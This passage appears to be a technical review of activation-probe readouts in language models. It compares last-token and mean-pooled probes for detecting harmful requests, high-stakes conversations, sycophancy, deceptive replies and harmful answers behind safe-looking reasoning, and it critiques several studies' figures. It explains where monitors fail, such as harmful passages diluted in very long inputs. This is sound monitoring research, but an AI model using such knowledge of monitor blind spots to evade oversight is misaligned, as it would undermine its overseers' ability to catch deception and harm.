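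Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness groups to build a detector called Latent Guard. It correctly classified 75% of the persuasively worded harmful requests that Qwen2 had answered, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal. But the harmfulness direction varied more between types of risk than the refusal direction did, so a probe trained on one type may not detect another.

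### A comparison with a puzzling first-token score

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) compared last-token and mean-pooled readouts for detecting harmful requests. At each layer, they estimated a harm direction from last-token states, using a difference of means adjusted for the variation within each class. They scored each request at every layer, reduced the scores to seven numbers, such as the final score and how steadily the scores rose, and gave these to a very small neural network.

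The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, out of 100. Mohammad and Bayazıt describe the test set as WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. But the last-token scores match their averages over eight test sets, so the table probably shows those averages.

| Readout | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 80.6 | 79.3 | 82.4 |
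| Mean | 84.1 | 83.7 | 87.2 |
| Last token | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| Last token, random directions | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

The first row can't be right if "first token" means the first position of the prompt. With a shared start token, the state there is the same for every request, so the classifier would have to give every request the same label. One class would then have an F1 of 0, and macro-F1 would be below 50. If "first token" means the first word of the request, the classifier would have to judge requests from words such as "How" or "Write", and a score of about 80 would still be surprisingly high. The paper doesn't define the term, saying only that this token captures the initial context.

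The random directions are a more useful baseline. On Llama, the learned directions scored 9.1 points higher than random ones at the last token. Switching to the mean lowered the score by 2.2 points, about a quarter of that advantage.

Even this loss may not be due to averaging. Mohammad and Bayazıt define the harm direction using last-token states, and they describe the comparison as a choice of which state to project onto it. If they did not estimate a new direction for the mean, the comparison has the same mismatch between training and scoring that Sadeghi and Becker found with max pooling. They also scaled each vector to length 1 before scoring it. If the average included a very large first state, that state would have made up much of the scaled vector and made all requests look more alike.

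It is also unclear whether the last token detected harmfulness or refusal. If the requests were in a chat template, the last token was a template token, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal. When Mohammad and Bayazıt removed the harm direction from one layer of Llama, the refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 61.0%. This drop doesn't show which of the two the direction represents, because Zhao and colleagues found that both the harmfulness and refusal directions affect refusals.

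### High stakes and deception in larger models

A conversation is high-stakes if the model's actions could have serious real-world consequences, as when a user asks for investment advice or help assessing whether a dam will fail. McKenzie and colleagues compared several ways to detect such conversations in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. In addition to the last token, the mean and the maximum, they tested a softmax probe, which gives high-scoring tokens more weight:

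score = p_1 s_1 + … + p_n s_n

p_t = exp(s_t/φ) / [exp(s_1/φ) + … + exp(s_n/φ)]

Here s_t is the score of token t and φ is a temperature. The soup sentence had token scores of 2, 6, 1, 11 and 10, with a mean of 6 and a maximum of 11. The softmax probe gives 10.7 with φ = 1, close to the maximum, and 7.6 with φ = 10, closer to the mean. McKenzie and colleagues also tested rolling means, which average the scores in every window of neighbouring tokens and keep the highest average. With a window of two tokens, the soup sentence scores 10.5.

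Bajwa and Poesio report that the softmax, mean and learned attention probes performed best in that study, while the last-token probe performed consistently poorly. McKenzie and colleagues argued that every token may provide context needed to judge the stakes, but this can't fully explain the gap, because the last token can attend to all that context. The last token's state must either fail to collect the evidence or hold it in a form that a linear probe doesn't detect reliably across conversations.

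Averaging has also worked well for detecting deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research trained logistic regression on Llama-3.3-70B to detect deceptive replies. They averaged the token scores of each reply, which amounts to mean pooling. According to Bajwa and Poesio, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying, a dataset in which the model plays characters who have a reason to lie. This score does not show that the last token would have done worse.

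### Five probes and three behaviours in one model

Bajwa and Poesio tested readouts for all three behaviours in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. They used difference of means and logistic regression, each with both the last token and the mean. The fifth probe used logistic regression with learned attention weights. Each behaviour had its own training data:

- For deception, they used 306 true facts, each with a system prompt that described the assistant as either honest or deceptive. The probe read only the unfinished fact in the reply, which was the same in both versions.
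- For high stakes, they used 3,000 requests written by GPT-4o, half of them high-stakes. The probe read all the words of the request.
- For sycophancy, a professor states a belief and asks for the model's opinion. A reply counts as sycophantic if it agrees with a false belief. The probe read only the reply.

They then tested the probes on new data. The high-stakes test used 2,984 real conversations with several turns. The sycophancy test replaced topics such as geography with arithmetic. The deception tests used two datasets, Roleplaying, with 742 examples, and AI Liar, with 54. The table shows AUROC.

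| Probe | High stakes | Sycophancy | Deception, AI Liar | Deception, Roleplaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last | 0.687 | 0.879 | 0.959 | 0.669 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.737 | 0.802 | 0.992 | 0.654 |
| Logistic regression, last | 0.686 | 0.847 | 0.818 | 0.554 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.774 | 0.825 | 0.974 | 0.706 |
| Logistic regression, learned attention | 0.755 | 0.861 | 0.989 | 0.657 |

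The mean-pooled readout detected high stakes better than the last token with both difference-of-means and logistic regression directions, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. The last token detected sycophancy better with both kinds of direction. The intervals for sycophancy do not overlap with difference of means (0.86 to 0.90 for the last token and 0.77 to 0.83 for the mean-pooled readout), but they do with logistic regression.

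For deception, the better readout depends on how the direction was estimated. On Roleplaying, the mean led by 0.152 with logistic regression, but the last token led by 0.015 with difference of means, a difference well within the margin of error. On AI Liar, the mean did better with both methods, but 54 examples are too few to measure its lead precisely.

The choice of layer may have favoured the mean. For each behaviour, Bajwa and Poesio picked the layer where a mean-pooled difference-of-means probe did best on the training data, which was layer 12 of 32 for deception, 20 for high stakes and 19 for sycophancy. The last token might have done better at a different layer, so its lead on sycophancy is more convincing and the mean's lead on high stakes is slightly less convincing.

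AUROC can also be a poor guide to how a probe performs at the strict thresholds that monitors often need. At a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, logistic regression caught 5.1% of high-stakes conversations with the mean and 5.5% with the last token. The mean's large lead in AUROC disappears, and neither probe would be much use on its own. For sycophancy, a difference-of-means probe caught 20.0% with the last token but only 1.8% with the mean.

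### Where the evidence is in each text

Bajwa and Poesio attribute the results to where the evidence lies in the text. For example, in their sycophancy data, a professor claims that Bishkek is in Germany. The sycophantic reply is "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany." The honest reply differs only in its last word, which is "Kyrgyzstan".

The sycophantic reply has 12 tokens. The first ten match the honest reply, so the causal mask makes their hidden states identical too. Only the states at "Germany" and the full stop can separate the two replies. Under the simple model with independent noise, an average over 12 tokens needs at least four informative tokens to beat a single informative one. The last token, the full stop, comes right after "Germany". The learned attention probe could also put more weight on that word, and in one example it gave the answer token 38% of the total weight.

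It is less clear whether the probes detected sycophancy or just agreement. In the training data, 29% of the replies labelled honest also agree with the professor, because the professor is right. A probe that detects only agreement would score these as high as the sycophantic replies, giving it an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or 0.855. On held-out examples from the training topics, the last-token probes scored 0.975 and 0.976, so they must have detected more than agreement. On arithmetic, the best score was 0.879, which is only slightly better than a probe that detects only agreement would get if the share of honest agreement is the same there. Bajwa and Poesio note that they did not directly compare sycophantic with honest agreement.

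High stakes are usually apparent from many parts of a conversation, which favours averaging. The training requests had a median of 58 tokens, compared with six for the deception data, so averaging could also cancel more noise. On held-out requests similar to the training data, logistic regression scored 0.993 with the mean and 0.968 with the last token. The mean's lead grew from 0.025 on these requests to 0.088 on the real conversations.

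The gap may be larger because the last token in training was always the end of a user's request. The real conversations have several turns, and the two examples that Bajwa and Poesio give end with a message from the assistant. A probe trained at the end of requests may work poorly at the end of an assistant message, even if the state there contains the relevant information. Averaging is less sensitive to how a text ends, since each token has only a small weight.

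A similar change may explain why logistic regression did so badly on deception with the last token. The training replies stop mid-sentence, while the test replies are complete. With fewer than 500 training texts and 4,096 numbers in each state, logistic regression could easily have fitted details specific to the unfinished sentences. Difference of means is less able to fit such details, and its last-token probe did better.

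The two deception tests also differ in where the evidence of deception appears. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive replies are identical, as in training, and only the system prompt differs. Every state in the reply can therefore reflect whether the reply is deceptive. In Roleplaying, the lie is in the reply. For example, a student who has not done an assignment either admits it or invents a family emergency. The training data contained no contrasts of this kind, and no readout scored above 0.706.

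Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored much higher on Roleplaying with a similar method and a model about nine times as large. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the likely reason. If so, the choice of model mattered more on this dataset than whether the readout used the mean or the last token.

### What template tokens do to an average

McKenzie and colleagues kept the template tokens, which made up 53% of a row in Bajwa and Poesio's version of the high-stakes data. They still found that the mean was among the best readouts, so the template tokens can't have diluted it severely in their tests.

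Template tokens can distort an average more when texts differ in length. Bajwa and Poesio's two example requests have 19 and 24 content tokens, and the template adds 31 tokens to each. If every content token scores 1 and every template token scores 0, the averages are 19/50, or 0.38, and 24/55, or 0.44, so the longer request seems to have higher stakes even though its content scores the same. Without the template tokens, both requests average 1.

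This calculation treats all template states as constant, but the states of template tokens after the request can vary with the request. Zhao and colleagues found that these states can also reflect whether the model will refuse. An average that includes them therefore mixes evidence of harmfulness with evidence of refusal. Averaging only over the request's tokens is safer if a probe should detect harmfulness regardless of how the model responds.

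### Short harmful passages in long inputs

Dilution is worst when a short harmful passage appears in a very long input. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into this problem with probes that detect harmful cybersecurity requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs. The long test inputs consisted mostly of ordinary code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

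The table shows the percentage of attacks that each probe missed and the percentage of ordinary long inputs that it wrongly flagged.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Attention, highest rolling mean | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 |
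| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

If 100 tokens in an input of 900,000 each score 10 points higher than usual, the average score rises by about 0.001. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold using short inputs, where the same 100 tokens would raise the average far more. The miss rate of 99.13% therefore doesn't prove that the averages of harmful and harmless long inputs are indistinguishable. A lower threshold for long inputs might have caught more attacks, but it would also have flagged more ordinary inputs.

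The first two rows show that the token scores still contained useful information. Kramár and colleagues trained both probes by averaging the scores over the whole input, and the probes differ only in how they combine the scores during testing. The second probe computes a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, then keeps its highest value. This change alone reduced the share of missed long attacks from 99.13% to 1.73%.

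Learned attention weights can favour the relevant tokens, but they did not solve the problem by themselves. If one relevant token has an attention score 8 points higher than all the others, it gets about 3,000 times the weight of any other token. Its share of the total weight is about 75% in an input of 1,000 tokens but falls to about 0.3% in an input of 900,000, because the small weights of the other tokens add up.

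Taking the maximum score avoids dilution but can cause false alarms on long inputs. The highest of 1,000 independent, normally distributed scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of 900,000 is about 4.8. A threshold that works for short inputs can therefore be too low for long ones. The probe that used the highest moving average flagged 13.55% of ordinary long inputs, while the one that used the mean flagged 0.5%.

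For further tests, Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise: a probe that computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest one. A short harmful passage can fill a window, while a single token with an unusually high score affects the result less than it would if the probe took the maximum over individual tokens. The probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of ordinary long inputs. Training an attention probe on long inputs gave similar results but cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones.

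Averaging also did poorly on conversations where harmful intent became clear only over several turns. The linear mean probe missed 63.32% of these, compared with 26.25% for the probe with windows. Part of this gap may be due to the training settings, which Kramár and colleagues tuned for larger probes. On public classification tasks, their linear mean probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression from earlier work reached about 0.95. Their main comparison has no last-token probe, so it does not show whether the final state would have retained a harmful passage from much earlier in the input.

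## Does the answer change for text the model writes itself?

In the few comparisons so far, averaging beat the last token by a wide margin on replies and reasoning, a clearer result than on prompts. This advantage may not depend on the model having written the text, because averaging can also work well when one model reads another's text.

### How a reply differs from a prompt

A model computes its states for a prompt from words someone else chose. When the model generates a reply, the program picks each token from the model's predictions and adds it to the input.

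The states of a reply mix what the model computed from the prompt with the effects of its earlier output. Suppose a prompt asks for a review of a soup, and the reply so far is "The soup was". The state at "was" might give "cold" a probability of 0.6 and "delicious" 0.4. If the program picks "cold", all later states can reflect a complaint, even though the model could easily have written praise.

For this reason, Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, read the last prompt position, before the reply starts. In one experiment, Kazei changed the hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B so that the model would begin its reply like a refusal instead of giving a wrong answer. Only about a third of these replies became refusals. Forcing the same opening words without changing the state gave the same rate, so the change seems to have affected the rest of the reply mainly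 through those words.

A model computes states the same way for prompts and replies. If a finished reply is fed back into the model after the same prompt, its states come out the same, apart from rounding. But a reply consists of words to which the model assigned high probability, and it often adds information that the prompt lacks. It also comes after the prompt, so all its states can depend on the whole prompt. Echo embeddings get this last benefit by repeating the text.

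The pass that produces a reply's final token does not compute a state for that token. A last-token readout of the whole reply therefore needs one more pass through the model, or else it has to use the state one position earlier.

### Averaging over 128 generated tokens

In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (ICML 2026), Wang, Isola and Cheung gave 1,024 captions of Wikipedia images, without the images, to Qwen3-14B. Each prompt asked the model to imagine what the scene would look like. The model started to reason about the scene, and the researchers stopped it after 128 tokens.

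They then tested whether captions of similar-looking images had similar vectors. They made a table K, in which K_ij is the dot product of the vectors for captions i and j, and a matching table L for the images, using vectors from the image model DINOv2. After removing the diagonal and correcting for row and column averages, they computed

alignment = (sum of K_ij L_ij) / √[(sum of K_ij²) · (sum of L_ij²)]

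This works like a correlation between the two tables. It is 1 if they have the same pattern and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Readout, final layer | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Mean over generated tokens | 0.411 |
| Largest value of each entry over generated tokens | 0.351 |
| Attention-weighted mean over generated tokens | 0.293 |
| Best single generated token | 0.291 |
| Mean over prompt tokens | 0.184 |

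The researchers chose the single position that aligned best with the images, which gave it an advantage, but it still scored far below the mean. Averaging over the prompt, by contrast, did no better than the best single tokens near its end.

The gap between 0.411 and 0.184 probably overstates the benefit of generating text. Prompt states matched the images best when read from the middle layers, while generated states matched them well in late layers, so comparing the two at the final layer favors the generated states.

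Wang, Isola and Cheung also compared each caption's ten nearest captions with the ten nearest neighbours of its image. Random vectors would share about 1% of these neighbours. The last column shows how far down the list of most similar captions the first of the image's ten neighbours appears.

| Readout | Neighbours shared | Median rank of first match |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text, mean | 12.1% | 7 |
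| Caption, mean | 7.8% | 12 |
| Caption, last token | 6.2% | 19 |
| Generated text, last token | 2.9% | 39 |

The last generated token did worst, even though it could attend to the caption and everything the model had written about it. This may be partly because the text was cut off at 128 tokens. In an example about the Poolbeg power station in Dublin, the text ends with "Now", the first word of a new paragraph. The last token of a finished description might do better.

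In this test, averaging also helped with the captions themselves, so whether the mean beats the last token on a prompt depends on the measure as well as the text.

### What the controls exclude

Averaging does not create alignment where the captions and images have nothing in common. When the researchers shuffled the images so that each caption had the wrong one, alignment fell to the level of unrelated tables. Adding random noise to the averaged vectors lowered alignment with the correct images but made no difference with the shuffled ones.

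These controls do not rule out that averaging helps by cancelling noise. Wang, Isola and Cheung argue that different parts of the generated text hold complementary information. They averaged each third of the text separately, tried 210 ways of weighting the three averages, and found that a mixture did better than any single third. The result was similar for maths problems, science questions and descriptions of proteins.

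However, a mixture can do best even if all three parts hold the same information, because mixing them cancels noise. Another experiment gives better evidence that the parts hold complementary information. The researchers generated text from captions of three different regions of the same image. Each text described something the others left out, and a mixture again did best.

Word order and context account for part of the alignment. When the model reread the generated text with its words shuffled, alignment fell but stayed above chance, so some of the useful information comes from which words the text contains, regardless of order.

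The states also depend on more than the words at their own positions. The researchers switched off the reasoning mode and put "Let me recall what I know" at the start of each reply. Alignment rose sharply during this phrase, even though the phrase is the same for every caption and describes no scene. The phrase may lead the model to retrieve facts about the scene before it writes any of them.

### When another model wrote the text

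Wang, Isola and Cheung tested whether authorship matters by having Qwen3-14B and the smaller OLMo3-7B-Think read each other's text. Qwen3's alignment kept rising as the average covered more tokens of its own text, but with OLMo3's text it rose and then fell. The researchers suggest that OLMo3's text conflicted with what Qwen3 had learned. For example, OLMo3 placed the Poolbeg power station near Toronto.

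In the opposite test, OLMo3's states aligned better with the images when it read Qwen3's text than when it read its own. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a model benefits from reading its own words, and the accuracy of a description may matter more than which model wrote it. But a good text isn't always enough, since alignment did not rise steadily with averaging when gpt-oss-20B read Qwen3's text.

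A model could also read a human-written description of the same length as the generated text. If the model's averaged states aligned equally well with the images, the benefit would come from the extra description and not from writing it.

### Finding the step where an agent failed

AI agents work in steps, such as sending a message or using a tool, and one bad step can ruin the rest. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, tried to identify the bad step from a model's hidden states. They gave a frozen model the task and the transcript up to and including a given step, then averaged its hidden states over that step's tokens to get a vector v.

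They then collected such vectors from other failed runs, without labels for the bad steps, and computed the main directions in which they varied. Most of the steps were ordinary, so a suitable set of these directions should describe ordinary behaviour. A step that has little in common with them gets a high error score:

score = 1 / (average of (v · direction)² over the chosen directions + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The step with the highest score is the prediction. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on two subsets of each benchmark, Who&When and TraceElephant.

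| Test set | Qwen3.5-9B, last | Qwen3.5-9B, mean | DeepSeek-8B, last | DeepSeek-8B, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated by algorithm | 29.10 | 39.15 | 29.10 | 38.62 |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 22.99 | 33.33 | 22.99 | 28.74 |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | 24.03 | 33.33 | 24.81 | 40.31 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 21.01 | 21.01 | 24.64 | 29.71 |

The mean did better in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. The test sets are small, though, so the 10-point lead in the first row amounts to about six more correct predictions out of 63 transcripts.

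The full method also passes part of each step's error score back to the earlier steps it attends to, because a late failure may result from an early mistake. In the first test with Qwen3.5-9B, this raised accuracy to 47.62% with the mean but only to 29.63% with the last token.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues explain that the final state "mostly reflects what comes next", which fits the effect of next-token training described earlier. In their setup, the step being scored always ends a user's message, so the next token is probably the same marker for every step, which could make the final states look alike. They did not test this explanation separately. They also say their additional tests changed one setting at a time, so they probably read the last token at a layer chosen for mean pooling.

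The score depends on the length of the vector v, which can vary with the length of the step being averaged. The researchers therefore checked whether the method was only detecting long or short steps. Choosing the longest step was correct only 8 to 20% of the time. When they scaled all vectors to length 1 and chose the directions again, accuracy was 22 to 35%, so some of the signal does not depend on vector length.

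Other agent systems wrote these transcripts, so the reading model processed them as prompts. The results support averaging over an agent's steps, but they are not evidence that averaging works especially well on a model's own output.

### Maximum, average and last token in reasoning traces

Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used states from the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the answer would be harmful. They tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and four kinds of training data. The average AUROC was 0.925 with the maximum, 0.913 with the mean and 0.720 with the last token.

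The small difference between the maximum and the mean is weak evidence about the readouts because the probes were different. For the maximum, the researchers passed every state through a small neural network and kept the largest value of each output. For the mean and the last token, they used a simpler classifier that models each class as a normal distribution. The gap of 0.193 between the mean and the last token is stronger evidence because both used the same type of classifier.

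Even this gap may be partly due to a mismatch between the probe's training and test texts. Some of the training texts ended with a fixed phrase, "The above content is", and a probe trained on the state there may not work at the end of a reasoning trace. Consistent with this, the last-token probe did much better when it was trained on the model's own reasoning. A score read at a single position can also depend on luck. In one long trace, the last-token probe's score moved by about 0.26 from one token to the next.

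The first version of the paper reported AUROCs for the mean that average about 0.48 across four models, and concluded that only the maximum worked. Chrabąszcz and colleagues later traced the low AUROCs to rounding. Their classifier computes a large score for each class and compares the two. In the bfloat16 format, numbers just above 2,000 are 8 apart, so scores of 2,001 and 2,003 both become 2,000. With 32-bit numbers, the mean worked almost as well as the maximum.

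Scoring every token also shows how the evidence develops, which a plain average discards. The researchers calculated the trend, volatility and final level of each text's scores and gave them to a second classifier. This classifier improved on the maximum score alone in 89 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, and was significantly worse in 14. The gains were largest where the original probe was weak.

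Good average results can hide failures on the cases that matter most. In 508 cases, the written reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful. At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe answers, the maximum caught 38.4% of these cases and the second classifier caught 42.1%. This difference could be due to chance.

A probe that predicts the outcome of a trace also doesn't necessarily find the step that caused it. Subhnil, Belkhiter and Miehling (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested a probe for correct answers on an 8-billion-parameter model. Among incorrect traces, it missed 81% of those in which a single step had made recovery impossible, and 47% of those in which another attempt would have succeeded. A probe trained differently on the same states missed a larger share of the second kind than of the first.

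A single token's state can still contain a lot of useful information. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) took the states of single tokens from written reasoning about arithmetic and inserted them at the end of a prompt that asked for a direct answer. This often produced the correct answer in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, even when the written reasoning had been wrong. But some tokens' states were more useful than others, and a fixed last-token readout may miss the best ones.

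### Costs and limits

Generating text just to get a better vector is expensive. A model can process a caption in one pass, but 128 generated tokens take about 128 passes, one after another. For a search engine with a million documents, that would mean generating 128 million tokens. A monitor that checks replies has no such extra cost, because the model computes the states anyway. The monitor can keep a running average:

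new mean = old mean + (new state − old mean) / number of tokens

The results with image captions also don't show that averaging would detect truth, harmfulness or deception in a reply. Alignment describes the similarities within a whole set of texts, and alignment with an image model depends mainly on information about how things look. A probe can detect a property that hardly affects similarity, so a readout could keep or lose the property a monitor needs whether its alignment is high or low.

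The reasoning-trace study tests detection directly, but only for harmful answers and mathematical errors.

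## What do comparisons across many concepts show, and how should one be run?

Neither the last-token nor the mean-pooled readout is better in general. In the largest comparison, the mean-pooled readout scores only 0.006 AUROC higher on average, and which one is better depends on the model and the concept. Problems in that comparison's data and scoring could easily produce a gap of this size.

### Nineteen readouts and seventeen concepts

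*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) tests 19 readouts on 17 concepts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The concepts include sentiment, toxicity, academic tone, hedging and the use of conditional clauses. Most passages are 300 to 500 tokens long, and for most concepts, about 700 passages have the property and 700 lack it. The test divides the passages into five folds and scores each fold with a probe trained on the other four.

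The table shows AUROC averaged over the 17 concepts for eight of the readouts.

| Readout | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of four segment means | 0.7802 | 0.7836 | 0.7758 | 0.7799 |
| Mean | 0.7673 | 0.7751 | 0.7676 | 0.7700 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.7688 | 0.7752 | 0.7538 | 0.7659 |
| One random token | 0.7661 | 0.7718 | 0.7568 | 0.7649 |
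| Last token | 0.7768 | 0.7642 | 0.7509 | 0.7640 |
| Largest value of each entry | 0.7506 | 0.7527 | 0.7393 | 0.7475 |
| "CLS" token | 0.6624 | 0.6669 | 0.6605 | 0.6633 |
| First token | 0.5003 | 0.4981 | 0.5071 | 0.5018 |

The mean beat the last token on Gemma and Mistral but lost to it on Llama. Agarwal also ranked the 19 readouts within each combination of concept and model. The mean had an average rank of 6.97 and the last token 13.12. This difference isn't significant under the study's test, which requires average ranks to be more than 8.07 apart. The top-ranked readout, with an average rank of 4.70, differs significantly from the last token.

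The choice of layer may have favored the mean-pooled readout, because Agarwal used one layer per model, the one where that readout scored highest. To support this choice, Agarwal reports rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between the scores at different layers. But these correlations cover all combinations of concept and readout, and scores differ far more between concepts than between readouts. The correlations would therefore be high even if the last token scored above the mean at some layers and below it at others.

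### A winner that should equal the mean

The winning readout divides a passage into four segments of equal length, averages the states in each segment and then averages the four results. If the number of tokens is divisible by four, this is the plain mean:

(1/4) · [(sum of segment 1)/(n/4) + … + (sum of segment 4)/(n/4)] = (1/n)(h_1 + … + h_n)

If the number of tokens in a passage isn't a multiple of four, the last segment is up to three tokens shorter than the others. A passage of 301 tokens has three segments of 76 tokens and one of 73, so the final 73 tokens get about 3% more weight than in the plain mean. Such a small change is unlikely to raise the average AUROC by 0.01.

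Rounding matters more in short texts. A 17-token text is split into segments of 5, 5, 5 and 2 tokens, so the last two tokens get about twice their usual weight. If rounding caused the winner's lead over the mean, the lead should be largest for toxicity and deference, the two concepts with short texts. On Llama, the lead was largest for conditional clauses, at 0.076, where the passages are long. The winner led by only 0.005 on toxicity and trailed by 0.003 on deference.

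The code may not match the definition. If it joined the four segment means end to end instead of averaging them, a probe could weight the end of the passage separately. If it cut the segments from a padded input, the last segment could contain only a few real tokens, which would then count for much more. The scores for conditional clauses fit either explanation, because they rise as a readout concentrates on the end of the passage. On Llama, the mean scored 0.416, the four-segment readout 0.492, the last 16 tokens 0.592 and the last four 0.748.

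Two other readouts also have scores that don't fit their definitions. The first token and the "CLS" token have the same formula, h_1, but their average scores are 0.50 and 0.66. A single random token should be much noisier than an average over hundreds, but on film-review sentiment with Llama it scored 0.877 and the mean scored 0.878. That result would make more sense if the random readout averaged many randomly chosen tokens. Agarwal released the code, so others can check what each readout computes.

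### Scores below chance

Five concepts, including causation, contrast and hedging, have average scores of around 0.4. With 700 passages per class, an uninformative probe would usually score within about 0.03 of 0.5, so causation's average of 0.39 means its probes were wrong more often than chance would explain. Agarwal nevertheless calls the five scores near chance and concludes that the models don't represent these concepts well at the chosen layers.

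A likely cause is the way the passages were paired. For seven concepts, the passages without the property are rewrites of passages with it, with words such as "because" or "if" removed. The two versions have the same topic and nearly the same wording, so their hidden states are probably very similar. If the folds are drawn at random, there is an 80% chance that the other version of a test passage is in the training data with the opposite label. The probe can then learn to associate that topic with the wrong label for the test passage.

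Four toy texts show how this works. The first number in each state represents the topic and the second the complaint:

| Text | State |
|---|---|
| Soup review, complaint | (10, 1) |
| Soup review, complaint removed | (10, −1) |
| Laptop review, complaint | (−10, 1) |
| Laptop review, complaint removed | (−10, −1) |

Suppose the training set contains the laptop complaint and the soup rewrite. The difference of means is (−10, 1) − (10, −1) = (−20, 2). The held-out soup complaint scores −198 and the held-out laptop rewrite scores 198, so the AUROC is 0. If the training set instead contains both laptop reviews, the topic cancels out and the direction is (0, 2). The soup complaint then scores 2 and its rewrite scores −2, so changing only the split raises the AUROC from 0 to 1.

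The benchmark's results fit this explanation. On Llama, the mean-pooled readout scored well above chance on every concept with independently collected texts. It scored below 0.5 on six concepts, all of which use rewrites. Frustration, the exception among the rewrites, scored 0.87, perhaps because removing a writer's frustration changes more of the text. If split pairs are the cause, the low scores are weak evidence about what the models represent.

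Scores below 0.5 also distort the comparison between readouts. About 90% of the winner's lead over the mean on Llama comes from the six concepts on which both score below 0.5. The first token has an average rank of 13.00, slightly better than the last token's 13.12, even though its state is the same for every passage and so contains no information. It can outrank other readouts only because it stays at 0.5 on concepts where they fall to 0.4.

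### One concept decides the result on Llama

The last token's lead of 0.010 on Llama depends on one concept, conditional clauses, where it scored 0.693 and the mean scored 0.416. Without that concept, the mean leads by 0.007. On Gemma, leaving it out raises the mean's lead from 0.011 to 0.032.

Surprisingly, the end of a passage predicts whether conditional clauses appear anywhere in the preceding 300 or more tokens, while the average over all those tokens does not. The way the passages were cut could explain this. Cutting to a maximum length can end a passage mid-sentence, and a rewrite with some words removed may stop at a different place from the original. A probe on the last few tokens could detect that difference without detecting the conditional clauses.

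Other concepts may be too easy, because a probe can separate the classes by detecting where the texts came from. The texts with an academic tone are abstracts of scientific papers, and those without it are Reddit posts. The bureaucratic texts are summaries of US bills, and their counterparts are Yelp reviews. On Llama, both readouts score above 0.99 on these concepts. The "CLS" readout scored 1.000 on planning. If it uses the first token of the passage, rather than the start token before it, that token alone separates the two classes.

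Only about six concepts have scores that are neither near the maximum nor mostly below chance. Agarwal reports that the winning readout beats the last token on these by 0.042 to 0.113 for every concept and model. The detailed results for Llama don't match this range. The winning readout leads by 0.075 on toxicity but only 0.007 on frustration, and the last token leads by 0.037 on sentiment and 0.200 on conditional clauses.

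### Does the method of finding a direction matter more?

Agarwal found that the method used to find a direction affects the score more than the readout does. Averaged over all concepts, readouts and models, the difference of means scored 0.737, logistic regression 0.731, principal component analysis 0.706 and a method called RepE 0.591. The gap of 0.147 between the best and worst methods is about nine times the gap of 0.016 between the best readout and the last token.

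But the nine-fold figure compares the gap between the best and worst methods with the gap between two fairly good readouts. The best and worst readouts are 0.278 apart, nearly twice the range of the methods. The two most common methods, difference of means and logistic regression, are only 0.006 apart, the same as the mean and the last token. The result is a good reason to avoid RepE on this kind of data, but it doesn't show that the readout is unimportant.

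The study is also unclear about which method produced the main scores. It defines its AUROC measure with logistic regression but says it fixed the method to the difference of means. The main scores average 0.7373, which exactly matches the row for the difference of means.

### Rhetorical questions favour the last token

Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) avoided two of these problems in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* by estimating a separate direction for each readout at every layer. They used Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish rhetorical questions from real requests for information. One dataset has 4,997 questions from Twitter, each with an earlier tweet as context, and the other has 971 paragraphs from Reddit.

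With the difference of means, both readouts scored about 0.60 to 0.65 in early layers. In deeper layers, the last token generally did better and reached about 0.8. Logistic regression on the last token reached 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit, and mean pooling did not beat it on either. Mean-pooled scores varied more between layers on Reddit, though with 384 training and 484 test paragraphs, some of this may be noise.

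A rhetorical question is often recognisable only from what follows it. In one of the Reddit paragraphs, the writer asks "Why not?" and immediately answers it. Because of the causal mask, the states at the question's tokens can't reflect that answer, but the last token's state can. This may be why averaging only the question's token states often did worse than using the last token on Reddit. On Twitter, where the question probably comes at the end of the input, the same average was often as good as the last token and sometimes slightly better.

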